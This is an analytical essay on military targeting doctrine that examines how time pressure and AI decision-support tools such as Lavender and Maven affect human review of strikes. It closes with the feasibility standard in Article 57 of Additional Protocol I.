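# Time pressure and which checks are feasible in deliberate and dynamic targeting

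## How a strike is decided and where it can be interrupted

A military strike is the use of a weapon, usually from a distance, against a particular person, object or place. Armed forces choose and rank targets and match a response to each in a process they call targeting. After someone notices a possible target and before the weapon takes effect, several people, and increasingly some software, can change, postpone or stop the strike. A check is any step that lets them do this. Checks take time, so they must fit within the decision window, which is the time between when a decision can first be made and when it can last make a difference. The window ranges from seconds for an incoming missile to months for a building.

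On one view, when machines set the pace, the only checks left are preset constraints, which are limits on area, period, target type or number of shots that people set before the engagement. Whether this is right depends on where in the process the checks occur and who has to take part in them.

### Kinds of strike

US and NATO planners sort strikes mainly by when the target enters the plan. The 2018 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, the US manual on targeting for operations involving several services, gives a detailed public account. A 2024 edition has replaced it but does not appear to circulate openly. The basic structure has lasted, as the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), issued in August, still covers the same phases and steps. NATO's counterpart is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), whose Edition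 B replaced Edition A that November.

Deliberate targeting means striking targets that planners selected, studied and approved in advance, usually over days to months. Some strikes are scheduled for a set time, and others are "on call", meaning they are planned but have no set time. Dynamic targeting means striking targets that a force found or selected too late for the planned process, usually within minutes or hours. A dynamic target may have been on a list for weeks without being selected for the current cycle, or it may be one that no one expected. The same kind of target, such as a radar station, can fall into either category depending on when planners select it.

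A time-sensitive target is one that the commander has ranked as needing an immediate response because it is fleeting or about to become dangerous. Under the 2018 doctrine, only the commander of the whole joint force can grant this status, and must first accept the higher risk of acting quickly. The commander normally decides the ranking in advance, and staffs prepare for such targets before anyone has located one. A typical example is a mobile missile launcher that is known to exist but has not been found. "Sensitive" is a separate label for targets that need review by the President or the Secretary of Defense, for instance because of likely civilian harm or diplomatic damage. A ballistic missile site can be both time-sensitive and sensitive, in which case the need for senior approval conflicts with the need for speed.

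This scheme has no target category for self-defense strikes. A self-defense strike is justified by an actual or imminent attack on one's own or partner forces, and a lower-level commander can often approve it. Labeling a strike as self-defense can therefore bypass people who would otherwise have reviewed it, but the strike is still subject to the law. Belgium entered a formal reservation to the NATO text on this point, objecting to a diagram in which the box for the law of armed conflict did not extend far enough beyond the box for self-defense.

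### The people and their instruments

The engagement authority is the person with the power to approve a particular strike. This may be a general, a ship's captain or, for some sensitive targets, the President. Commanders can delegate this authority, and for time-sensitive targets the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving it to whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the crew. That saves time and removes levels of command at which someone could object.

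The legal adviser, called a staff judge advocate in US headquarters, is a military lawyer who advises the commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander decides whether to strike. The operator flies the aircraft, steers the drone or works the launcher console, and is often the last person who can notice that something is wrong. All of them depend on intelligence analysts and targeting specialists, who compile the file on the target.

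In a coalition, a national officer may also be able to keep his country's forces out of a strike. NATO forces used to call this officer a "red card holder". NATO dropped the term from the 2021 edition of its targeting doctrine, but that edition still has a section on national approvals.

Rules of engagement are a command's orders on when and against whom its forces may use force, and they can be stricter than the law. The no-strike list names places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. A separate list names restricted targets, which are lawful targets with conditions on how they may be struck, such as a ban on cluster munitions or a requirement to call a particular agency first. Anyone who wants to exceed a condition must ask the headquarters that set it. The collateral damage estimate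 is a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian property that a given weapon would cause at a given place. Trained and certified staff normally produce it using a standard method.

Allies interpret these instruments differently. Under the 2021 NATO text, a hospital that the enemy uses as a command post keeps its protected status as long as it still treats patients. The United States rejected this wording, arguing that an object either is a military objective or is not, and that an enemy could otherwise shield a headquarters by placing it inside a working hospital. Lawyers from two allied countries may therefore agree on the facts but give an officer different answers about whether a listed building is open to attack.

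### The planned cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the planned process as a cycle of six phases, some of which staffs run at the same time. The cycle begins with the commander's guidance on objectives, priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, and who may validate one. There is no strike to stop at this stage, but many of the grounds for stopping one later come from this guidance.

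In target development, analysts then build a file on the potential target. They work out what function it performs for the enemy, how it fits into a larger system such as air defense or fuel supply, and which part of it to hit. If the file does not meet the standard, the target does not advance to the next stage.

Vetting is a second opinion from the intelligence agencies on whether a target is what the analysts think it is. It looks like the step best suited to catching a wrongly identified building, but it is optional, and an unfavorable reply does not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want vetting for targets that have a high risk of mistaken characterization or may have both military and civilian uses. They advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. NATO has removed vetting from its doctrine and left it to the member nations.

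Validation is the formal check in which a board or similar body asks whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass go onto the joint target list or the restricted list. Lawyers take part in validation. In its reservations to the alliance's text, the United States said its own doctrine requires intelligence, operations and legal staff to review targets.

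The third phase matches weapons to targets and produces the estimate of civilian harm. A high estimate may lead planners to choose a smaller bomb or a different hour. It may also send the decision to the Secretary of Defense or the President, who decide cases that exceed the regional command's limits. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that the estimate alone must not determine whether to strike or to refer the case.

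In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or amends the plan. Intelligence agencies can still object at this point that destroying a target would eliminate a valuable source of information, especially if a long time has passed since validation. The commander is working from a ranked list, so has to divide attention between a doubt about one entry and all the other entries.

Orders then go out to the units. During execution, staffs have to confirm that the target still matters and is still at its recorded location, and they can change or cancel the attack. The operator can also abort the attack until the weapon is released and, with some guided weapons, for a short time afterward. The sixth phase, assessment, follows the strike, so it can only prevent a mistaken repeat.

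### Find, fix, track, target, engage, assess

Fast strikes go through a shorter sequence inside the execution phase. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the steps publicly. The detailed procedures are in *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a restricted-distribution manual from ALSSA, the office that writes procedures common to the US services.

In the find step, a sensor or a patrol detects something that may be a target. Staff can discard it, put it on the no-strike list, keep watching, or hand it over to the planned process if nothing forces a quick decision. The last option deserves more attention than it gets, because it slows the strike down and makes all the checks described above possible again.

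In the fix step, sensors establish the object's exact location and, ideally, positive identification, which is the required degree of certainty that the object is a lawful target. Staff also estimate how long the target will stay vulnerable and use this to judge how much checking they have time for. If identification fails, the strike should stop.

Track: someone keeps the target in view. If they lose it, the process falls back to fixing and perhaps to finding.

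The target step repeats most of the planned cycle on a smaller scale. Staff validate the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, consult the no-strike and restricted lists, choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm, clear the airspace and obtain approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that this step can be slow because it has so many requirements, and they suggest starting parts of it during the earlier steps.

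In the engage step, the order goes to the crew, who must receive and understand it. The crew and their controllers keep watching for any change that might affect the decision. In the assess step, someone looks at the result, and a second attack may follow a confirmed miss.

On paper, the same general standards of diligence apply to deliberate and dynamic targeting. However, the Joint Chiefs of Staff add that staffs may know a dynamic target in less detail. The Joint Chiefs consider a target fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, which leaves a lot of room for judgment. The process can also be much faster. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may find and fix a target almost at once, then attack after a much shorter round of coordination and approval. The same steps still take place, but fewer separate people are involved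 in them.

An example that the Joint Chiefs of Staff reprint from a US Army journal combines deliberate and dynamic targeting. In 2003 a US-led task force in Afghanistan's Sami Ghar mountains had picked a target in advance, studied its pattern of movement, and used radio broadcasts and posters to tell civilians to keep away. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources located the target outside a remote village. Imagery staff assessed the potential collateral damage, the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target, and the aircraft received clearance to fire. The task force counted eight enemy dead. This is the attackers' own account of a success, so it doesn't show how reliable the checks were. It does illustrate how much a quick decision can draw on slow work done beforehand, such as the warnings to civilians, which could not have been improvised that night.

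### A blurred line

Odom, a retired brigadier general who mentors commanders in training exercises, argues in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* that US manuals never settle where deliberate targeting ends and dynamic targeting begins. He asks whether a target still counts as deliberate if planners selected it but a different sensor from the one planned found it and a different weapon hit it. He reports that in exercise after exercise, divisions (formations of many thousands of soldiers) abandon their deliberate plan on the day and hunt for targets as they appear. They also fail to record the results of the two methods separately, so they cannot tell which one worked. Rodriguez (2024), a warrant officer, similarly complains in *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC* that leaders sometimes think all targeting is dynamic.

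Odom offers no counts, his evidence comes from exercises, and his concern is military efficiency. If he is right, though, the habit also affects checks. When a division drops its plan, some findings from the earlier review remain valid, such as the finding that a depot belongs to the enemy's army, but the estimate of civilian harm is less likely to hold. That estimate applies to one weapon under one set of conditions, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that fairly small changes can make estimates of a weapon's effects inaccurate. Someone then has to redo the estimate of harm in the time left. A force may therefore believe it has the protections of the planned process when it is relying on those of the fast one.

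### When the enemy's weapon sets the deadline

In the strikes described so far, waiting often means losing the opportunity to strike. In air and missile defense, the enemy's weapon is already in flight, and its speed and distance set the deadline. A defender who waits past it will take the hit. Firing too readily is also dangerous, because the object on the radar may be an airliner or a friendly aircraft. The US military covers these engagements in *Countering Air and Missile Threats*, which the Joint Targeting School lists separately from the targeting manual. Boards, vetting requests and target folders are not used during such an engagement. The people who would have used them can influence it only beforehand, through the orders they write and the settings they choose.

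### Reactions to a questionable order

An order to strike may be unlawful, or it may rest on a mistake such as a wrong coordinate. It may also have been sound when the commander gave it but no longer be sound, for example because a bus has since pulled up outside the building. The person or machine that receives the order can do more than obey or refuse. The options in between are called graded responses, and only some of them work when no one is available to reply.

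| Reaction | What happens to the strike | Must another person answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | It goes ahead unless someone steps in | No, but a warning that nobody reads changes nothing |
| Query or request for confirmation | It waits for a reply | Yes |
| Counterproposal, such as a smaller weapon or a later hour | It waits for a choice | Yes |
| Referral to a legal adviser or a higher commander | It waits for someone with more knowledge or authority | Yes |
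| Delay | It waits for a set period or for a fresh look at the target | No |
| Narrower execution, such as fewer shots | It goes ahead in reduced form | No, if the order leaves room for it |
| Refusal | It stops, as far as the recipient is concerned | No, though someone else may carry out the order |

When an operator asks for confirmation and hears nothing, the outcome depends on the standing rule. If the rule is to proceed after a minute, the query serves only as a warning and a short delay. If the rule is to hold fire, silence works as a refusal, and a broken radio link can cancel a lawful and urgent strike. Whoever writes the rule therefore decides much of the outcome before the order exists.

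### Where AI enters

The most familiar use of AI in targeting is decision support, which is software that sorts intelligence and proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. It is used in target development and in the steps of finding and fixing targets. Though it makes no decisions itself, it affects how many candidate targets reach the people who check them and how long they can spend on each. Odom expects AI-enabled collection to make dynamic targeting far easier and to free it from geographical limits. He also thinks that in a war with Russia or China, a shortage of munitions and a surplus of targets would push forces back toward deliberate plans.

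AI could also check orders. The software would receive an order to strike, compare it with the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the latest imagery, and then respond in one of the ways in the table. It could make the comparison very quickly, but a query or referral would still need a reply from a person with the knowledge and authority to give one, and faster software would not make that person available.

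Finally, AI can be inside the weapon or the system that controls it, choosing what to engage after a person has launched it or switched it on. Some of these weapons let an operator intervene during the engagement. With the others, only the software can still interrupt the strike, within whatever limits people set beforehand.

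## How much time there is and who sets it

### The decision window

Someone who receives a doubtful order can query it, delay it or refer it only if there is time to do so. Part of the time is already spoken for. Sensors have to detect and locate the target, messages have to travel between the people involved, and the weapon has to get there. The decision window is what remains:

decision window = time until the target is lost or does harm − (sensing + communication + weapon flight)

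The available time starts when the target first appears and ends when it gets away, hides, or moves somewhere that rules out a strike, such as a crowded street. The three deductions from this time hardly matter for a building, but they can use up nearly all of it for an incoming missile. If the crew can still abort a guided weapon after release, they can also use part of its flight time, but only to decide whether to stop the strike.

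A check is feasible if its result arrives within the time available. A lawyer's objection that is sent in time but reaches the crew after impact cannot stop the strike.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A drone crew spots a vehicle that appears to be carrying fighters. In 20 minutes it will reach a town, where the crew would lose it in traffic and a strike would endanger residents. Fixing the vehicle's position takes 2 minutes, passing messages takes 1 and the weapon's flight takes 4, which leaves 13 minutes for checks. The officer in charge would like three. A legal adviser needs 5 minutes, a second drone with a better camera needs 6, and a higher commander needs 10.

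| Order of the checks | Total | Fits in 13 minutes? | What the commander has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, commander last | 21 minutes | No | Both results |
| Lawyer and second drone together, then the commander | 16 minutes | No | Both results |
| All three together | 10 minutes | Yes | Neither result |
| Second drone, then the lawyer, with no referral upward | 11 minutes | Yes | The commander takes no part |

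Running the checks in parallel keeps to the timetable, but all three people start from the same incomplete file, and the commander decides without the other two results. The lawyer has a similar problem if the legal answer depends on whether there are children in the vehicle, because nobody will have looked at it properly before the second drone arrives. The last arrangement avoids both problems, but it works only if a lower-ranking officer already has engagement authority.

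Whether all three checks fit depends on how the commander's 10 minutes are divided. Suppose the first 7 go on finding the commander and explaining the case, and the last 3 on the decision. All three checks then fit, because the lawyer's answer arrives at minute 5 and the drone's pictures at minute 6, in time for the commander to use both. A faster answer from the lawyer would save no time, since the commander's check takes longest and sets the total. Keeping the commander on an open line would save several minutes.

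The 20 minutes are also only an estimate. If the vehicle speeds up and arrives in 16, the window shrinks to 9 minutes, which is too short for the commander's check even with no other checks. If the window stays at 13 minutes, a 10-minute check has to start within the first 3, so an officer who spends 4 minutes deciding whether to call no longer has time for it.

Staffs used to set the order of checks through habit and written procedure, but they can now set it in software. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes decision-support systems in which users design the workflow, with steps that run in parallel or strictly in sequence as the commander requires. A staff can therefore keep a check but lose its influence by running it in parallel with the decision it should inform.

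Technology can also lengthen the window by reducing the time deducted for other steps. Jones and Kinsella, two academics writing in CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, point to the armed Predator drone, which from 2002 let the US follow a moving target and fire at it from the same aircraft. This removed the formula's deduction for bringing a weapon from somewhere else. More recently, C4ISRNET, a defense technology outlet, reported that a US Army corps using AI-supported software can pass on a target in under a minute. Neither change shortens the review itself, so if the deadline stays the same, the time saved could be spent on checking.

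### Deadlines from the enemy and from one's own side

Deadlines often shift, and the enemy sets some of them. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove off, so US headquarters could not control how long a launcher stayed in place. Jones and Kinsella recount in a CNA publication that a launcher could be miles away by the time US radar had located it.

Other deadlines come from the attacker's own plans. US air commands plan each day's flights in the joint air tasking cycle, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say has a lead time of 72 hours. Staff have to finish their work on a target in time for the cycle, even if the target is a bridge that will be there for decades. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco want AI tools to shorten the cycle so that air power can respond faster to events, while keeping quality and human judgment. A shorter cycle would help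 against targets that move, but for the bridge it would only bring the deadline forward, and any check that didn't get faster would take up more of the time available.

In War on the Rocks' *Targeting the Islamic State*, a former targeting officer for a Marine task force in Iraq describes how the task force spent several months in 2016 on a single bunker complex covering more than 45 square kilometers. The officer had to work out, mostly from drone footage, which of more than a hundred bunkers the Islamic State was using. The task force carried out 60 deliberate strikes in ten months, or about one every five days.

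In another of these planned strikes, time became short only at the end. The target was an adobe house on the Euphrates where the group stored weapons. Headquarters had approved the strike on condition that someone watch the site beforehand, because civilians walked along the road in front. Two aircraft were about to begin their final approach when four men came up from the river and went inside. A liaison officer immediately phoned to ask whether they were armed and whether the target was still valid. The targeting officer had seen them for a few seconds on a poor video feed and could not tell if they had weapons, but judged from earlier intelligence that they belonged to the group. The strike went ahead a few minutes later. The targeting officer admits not being sure the men were fighters, and describes the situation as ambiguous, with no time to consider it.

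But the house was a fixed target, and the deadline came from the aircraft. The officer gives no reason why they could not have circled, though there may have been a good one, such as fuel or another task. The deliberate process had included months of study and a condition on the approval, yet the last decision still had to be made in minutes, under a limit the attackers had set themselves.

One way to tell the two kinds of deadline apart is to ask what would happen if the decision were delayed by an hour. The enemy has set the deadline if the launcher would drive away or fire, and the attacker has set it if there would be fewer strikes that day. Whether a deadline set by the attacker can excuse a missed check is a separate legal question.

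The distinction is less clear in a large war. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill 2026), a paper from the London defense institute RUSI, draws on interviews with British officials, service members and companies. Many of the practitioners argued that because the enemy does not feel bound by legal and ethical safeguards, it would be too risky to accept the delay those safeguards cause. On this view the enemy sets an army's pace, because the slower army loses more soldiers. Jones and Kinsella quote a similar claim from the US Defense Department's AI strategy, that "speed wins". This is partly right when two artillery forces are hunting each other. But the argument concerns the campaign as a whole, and it doesn't follow that any particular depot or house has to be hit within the hour.

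Pressure from above can also take the form of a numerical goal. Tollast and colleagues report that the slides for the Digital Targeting Web, a British program meant to link sensors, commanders and weapons, set a goal of the form "XX targets in XX time". The slides also state that assurance, legalities, ethics and security must speed up the tempo and not hold it back. Tollast and colleagues object that safeguards add steps and so cannot make a cycle faster. They are nearly right, but a check that runs in parallel may add no time, and a check completed weeks earlier can spare a staff from repeating it on the day. Both require reviewers with time available, and working toward a set number of targets takes up that time.

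### Reviewers and cases

The decision window applies to one target at a time. When many targets share the same few reviewers, a second limit appears:

time per case = reviewers × working time ÷ cases

Twenty reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift have 14,400 minutes between them, which allows 14.4 minutes per target for 1,000 targets a day and 4.8 minutes for 3,000. Tollast and colleagues report that one European general has described a desire to identify 3,000 targets a day. Some of the review could come later, between identifying a target and striking it, but someone would still have to do it.

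An officer with the US Army's multidomain command in Europe told Army Times (2026) that the army may need to process more than 1,500 targets a day there, which he called "beyond the human scope". Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of 300 to 500 targets a day in the 2026 US campaign against Iran after the first three weeks. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a Georgetown study, reports that US Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour with AI support.

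| Cases | Where the figure comes from | Time per case for 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 a day | Low estimate for US strikes on Iran | 48 minutes |
| 500 a day | High estimate for US strikes on Iran | 28.8 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | Round number for comparison | 14.4 minutes |
| 1,500 a day | US Army expectation for a war in Europe | 9.6 minutes |
| 3,000 a day | A European general's ambition | 4.8 minutes |
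| 1,000 an hour | US Army goal | 72 seconds |

The figure of twenty reviewers is an assumption, because armed forces do not publish how many people do this work. By the same formula, a force would need 125 reviewers a day to give each of 3,000 targets half an hour. If the rules require two people to review each target independently, it would need 250.

These are upper limits because they assume that reviewers take no breaks and that cases arrive evenly. If 300 of the day's targets arrive in a single hour, the twenty people have 4 minutes for each, or a queue forms. Time spent in the queue counts against the decision window. In the vehicle example, the lawyer needs 5 minutes, but a lawyer who first has to spend 9 minutes on another case will answer after 14, which is too late. There are queues for sensors too. Tollast and colleagues expect that the sensors needed to confirm targets will be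 in high demand in populated areas, so the second drone in the example may be busy.

Reviewers may also spend more than the average time on some targets and less on others, and dividing their time well is the best remedy available with a fixed staff. With 3,000 targets, the twenty reviewers could spend one minute on each of 2,700 plain cases, such as tanks in open country, and have 39 minutes for each of the other 300. This works if the targets are sorted correctly, but a school wrongly placed among the plain cases would also get only one minute.

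Software may sort the targets. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's headquarters for modernization, wants a system that reduces 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000 engagements. The twenty reviewers have 14.4 minutes per target if they review only the final 1,000, but less than a minute and a half if they review all 10,000. Skipping the discarded 9,000 poses little risk to civilians, since nobody will strike those targets, but the reviewers then can't make the comparison that would show why the software ranked one building above another.

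Staffing affects who can approve strikes in the same way. Tollast and colleagues note that British ministers and senior officials grew used to close involvement during counter-terrorism campaigns, when a force might carry out one planned operation every few weeks and a few dynamic strikes a day. With hundreds of strikes a day, most decisions would have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. But one British official said that damage appears on social media immediately and ministers then have to answer for it, which may make them less willing to delegate. If ministers insist on reviewing strikes and requests back up at their level, their reviews will often come too late to be useful.

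### Reported approval times in Gaza

The shortest review times on public record come from Israel's war in Gaza and concern Lavender, which Israeli intelligence officers described to journalists as a system for marking suspected militants. By their account, the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many suspicious characteristics they had, and its list at one point held as many as 37,000 people (Fortune, 2024). In a passage from Yuval Abraham's original investigation, excerpted by Longreads (2024), one officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. UPI (2024) relays a similar statement to The Guardian from an officer who handled dozens of targets this way, and who may well be the same man. The officers spoke anonymously, and Fortune could not verify what they said.

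The Israeli military rejects this account. The IDF (2024), in an explanation it last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence that analysts already have, and says that being in the database is never sufficient grounds for an attack. It says its procedures require an analyst to examine each proposed target independently, an authorized intelligence officer to approve it, and an operational commander to weigh the expected civilian harm in each case before deciding whether to strike.

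These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The IDF describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did, mainly in the war's first weeks. An officer can carry out a required independent examination in only 20 seconds. Those 20 seconds were also not the whole human review if an intelligence officer and a commander looked at the case too. The IDF doesn't say how long these steps took, and doing so could strengthen its position considerably.

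Fifty targets at 20 seconds each, as in the officers' own account, take about 17 minutes. By the queue formula, a reviewer who spread the same fifty over a 12-hour shift would have over 14 minutes for each. A shortage of reviewers therefore cannot explain the 20 seconds unless these officers had a great deal of other work. Fortune's sources said the checks were short because the list was very long and most of the people on it mattered little. Another officer, in a report by Ynet, recalled constant pressure from above to supply more targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried checks to that pressure, tired analysts and a readiness to trust the machine.

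Clearing the whole list with some care would have been feasible. At 14.4 minutes a name, twenty reviewers could get through 37,000 names in 37 days. That is too slow for a commander who wants them all in the first two weeks, but the war went on far longer. If the officers' account is accurate, their own side had largely chosen the deadline.

According to the sources in Ynet's report, intelligence staff tested a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that the system was right 90 percent of the time, and the army then approved its extensive use. This bears on how checks change under pressure because a single advance check of the software in effect replaced much of the separate checking of each person. Testing a sample gives an estimate of how many names are wrong but doesn't identify which ones.

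### Maven, from exercises to Iran

The best-documented American system is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system for which the data company Palantir is reportedly the main contractor. According to Probasco, the software collects data from satellites and other sensors, and image-recognition programs highlight possible targets for analysts to examine. The software then carries the strike request through the chain of command to the unit that will fire, and returns the results to analysts who assess the damage. Without it, staff do most of this by hand. The system spread quickly, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that every US combatant command had licenses by early 2026.

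Probasco studied the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Between June 2023 and February 2024, she and her team interviewed people involved in the project. They also attended one exercise. Her most quoted finding is that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in US history.

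If both groups handled the same number of targets in the same time, the human time per target fell to about a hundredth. The time spent judging each target may have fallen less sharply, because much of the earlier work was probably copying, forwarding and searching, but nobody has published the share that went into judgment. Probasco set out to explain how the army built the system, and does not report how often its users got a target wrong. The exercises progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. They can show how fast a request moves, but offer much less evidence on how a hurried reviewer copes with a real town, where the enemy hides among civilians.

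The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour covers dismissing targets as well as choosing them, and army leaders want the decisions to be of high quality. Seventy-two seconds is plenty of time to reject a duplicate entry, but it would be enough to approve a strike on a building in a city only if nearly all the work had already been done.

The war with Iran was the first large campaign in which Maven reportedly played a central part. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. Tollast and colleagues cite reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, followed by hundreds a day for five weeks. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month. On the war's 32nd day, Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reported the Trump administration's own count, which was 11,000 for the United States.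 O'Connor describes a joint campaign, so his total may include Israeli strikes. These totals average about 340 to 430 a day, close to the think tank's estimate.

We cannot infer from this how long anyone spent on each target. Tollast and colleagues attribute the scale of the opening attack to decades of accumulated data, and note that Israel keeps a "bank" of targets that it compiles before a war and updates with the help of AI. Staff can review a banked target over months and strike it on the first morning. On the day, they only have to check whether the old findings still hold. For 900 strikes in 12 hours, twenty reviewers would have 16 minutes per strike to do so. One of the first day's strikes hit a school in Minab, which some reports have blamed on human error. After the first wave, the proportion of new targets presumably rose, and staff would have had to fit more review into the day.

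Maven's contribution is also uncertain. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance, and Newsmax treats its central role as an assumption. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, did confirm the use of AI tools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote him as saying that they can turn work that took hours or even days into seconds, and that humans will always make the final decision to shoot. He did not say which work he meant. Sifting sensor data in seconds would leave people more of the available time, whereas reviewing a target in seconds would shorten the review itself.

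Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that planning about a thousand targets in the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At that rate, someone working 12 hours a day without a day off would have about 5 minutes per target. Sankar was describing his own company's product, and he did not explain how much checking the work included. If it included the human review, the rate would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the software gives reviewers more time.

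### Does AI give the time back?

Those who expect AI to improve checks have a reasonable case. The former officer in War on the Rocks spent much of the deployment watching drone footage that at least two people had already watched, and pasting screenshots into PowerPoint. The officer believes that with AI sorting the footage, the task force would have completed the bunker file in weeks instead of months. On this argument, the standards for a valid target are fixed, so faster collection lets a staff meet them sooner. Better sensors might also have settled the doubt about the four men at the house by showing one of them hiding a weapon, or all of them putting away fishing nets. The IDF similarly argues that its tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

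Critics reply that armed forces will spend the saved time on more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that these systems mainly serve to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. The critics' strongest evidence comes from armed forces. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, published by a NATO-affiliated center for air power, calls for targeting capacity to rise more than tenfold without more human targeteers. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary on Gaza, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Even the officer in War on the Rocks counts a higher tempo among the benefits.

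Some invented numbers help to locate the disagreement. Suppose that each target takes 120 minutes of preparation and 24 minutes of review. Twenty people with 12-hour shifts can then handle 100 targets a day. Now software cuts the preparation to 12 minutes:

| What the command does with the saving | Staff | Targets a day | Review per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the number of targets | 20 | 100 | 132 minutes |
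| Keeps the review time | 20 | 400 | 24 minutes |
| Raises the number of targets tenfold | 20 | 1,000 | 2.4 minutes |
| Cuts the staff | 5 | 100 | 24 minutes |

The software is identical in every row, so both sides can be right about what the technology does. The outcome depends on who sets the number of targets and the size of the staff. Even a fixed standard, such as reasonable certainty, leaves room for judgment, and a reviewer with 2.4 minutes may come to accept less evidence than one with 24.

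Munitions supply could limit the number of strikes. If a force has only enough missiles for 300 strikes a day, it can't strike 3,000 targets a day even if it finds them, so its staff has a reason to spend time choosing well. Odom expects such shortages in a major war, as do Tollast and colleagues. Large numbers of cheap drones would raise the limit. The evidence so far favors the critics on intentions, since nearly all the published goals concern volume and speed. There is much less evidence on what has happened to review times.

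Systems like Maven pass requests along digitally, so they could record when a reviewer opened a file, what the reviewer looked at and when the approval came. Comparing those times before and after a unit adopted the software, along with the numbers of targets and reviewers, would show how the unit used the time it saved. The comparison would have to separate banked targets from new ones, because the months of review that banked targets had already received would otherwise go uncounted.

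Time spent is still only a proxy for the quality of review. Knowing the share of proposed targets that reviewers reject would help, but that share could fall either because the proposals have improved or because the reviewers have stopped checking. A command could distinguish these explanations by planting false targets among the real ones in exercises and counting how many get through at different workloads. It could also have independent investigators examine a random sample of actual strikes.

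Almost none of this is public. Tollast and colleagues acknowledge that there is little detailed data on whether checks in recent campaigns were sufficient, and hope that armed forces are testing this internally. Figures for civilian harm exist, but they cannot fill the gap on their own. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) associates the introduction of early military AI in Somalia with increased civilian harm and finds no evidence that it reduced harm. Hastier review could produce that pattern, but so could more strikes or looser orders.

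Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September 2026 hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. Review times would be an obvious thing for Congress to request, but part of the record may be missing. According to Jones and Kinsella in CNA, the US military says it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes, and without that information nobody can compare strikes that involved AI with those that did not.

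## What the law of war requires when time is short

A commander with 13 minutes available and 16 minutes' worth of checks has to leave something out. For the most part, the law of war requires an attacker to do what is feasible. It doesn't fix how long a decision must take or list checks that every strike must pass.

The main text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party, but Schmitt and Schauss (2019) note in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that it generally accepts the Protocol's main targeting rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

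### Article 57

| Clause | Duty | Limit in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians in military operations | None |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Verify that the target is military and that the Protocol allows an attack on it | "Everything feasible" |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm | "All feasible precautions" |
| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage | None |
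| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack on a target that is not military or has special protection, or if the expected civilian harm is excessive | Applies once the problem "becomes apparent" |
| 57(2)(c) | Warn civilians effectively and in advance | "Unless circumstances do not permit" |
| 57(3) | Attack the target that endangers civilians least | Applies if several targets offer a similar advantage |

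Quéguiner (2006) argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that the duty of constant care has legal force of its own, though some lawyers read it as only a preamble. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross writing in a personal capacity, points out that the clause covers "military operations", which include troop movements before any fighting, while the next paragraph covers only attacks. On his reading, a commander can owe constant care well before anyone has picked a target.

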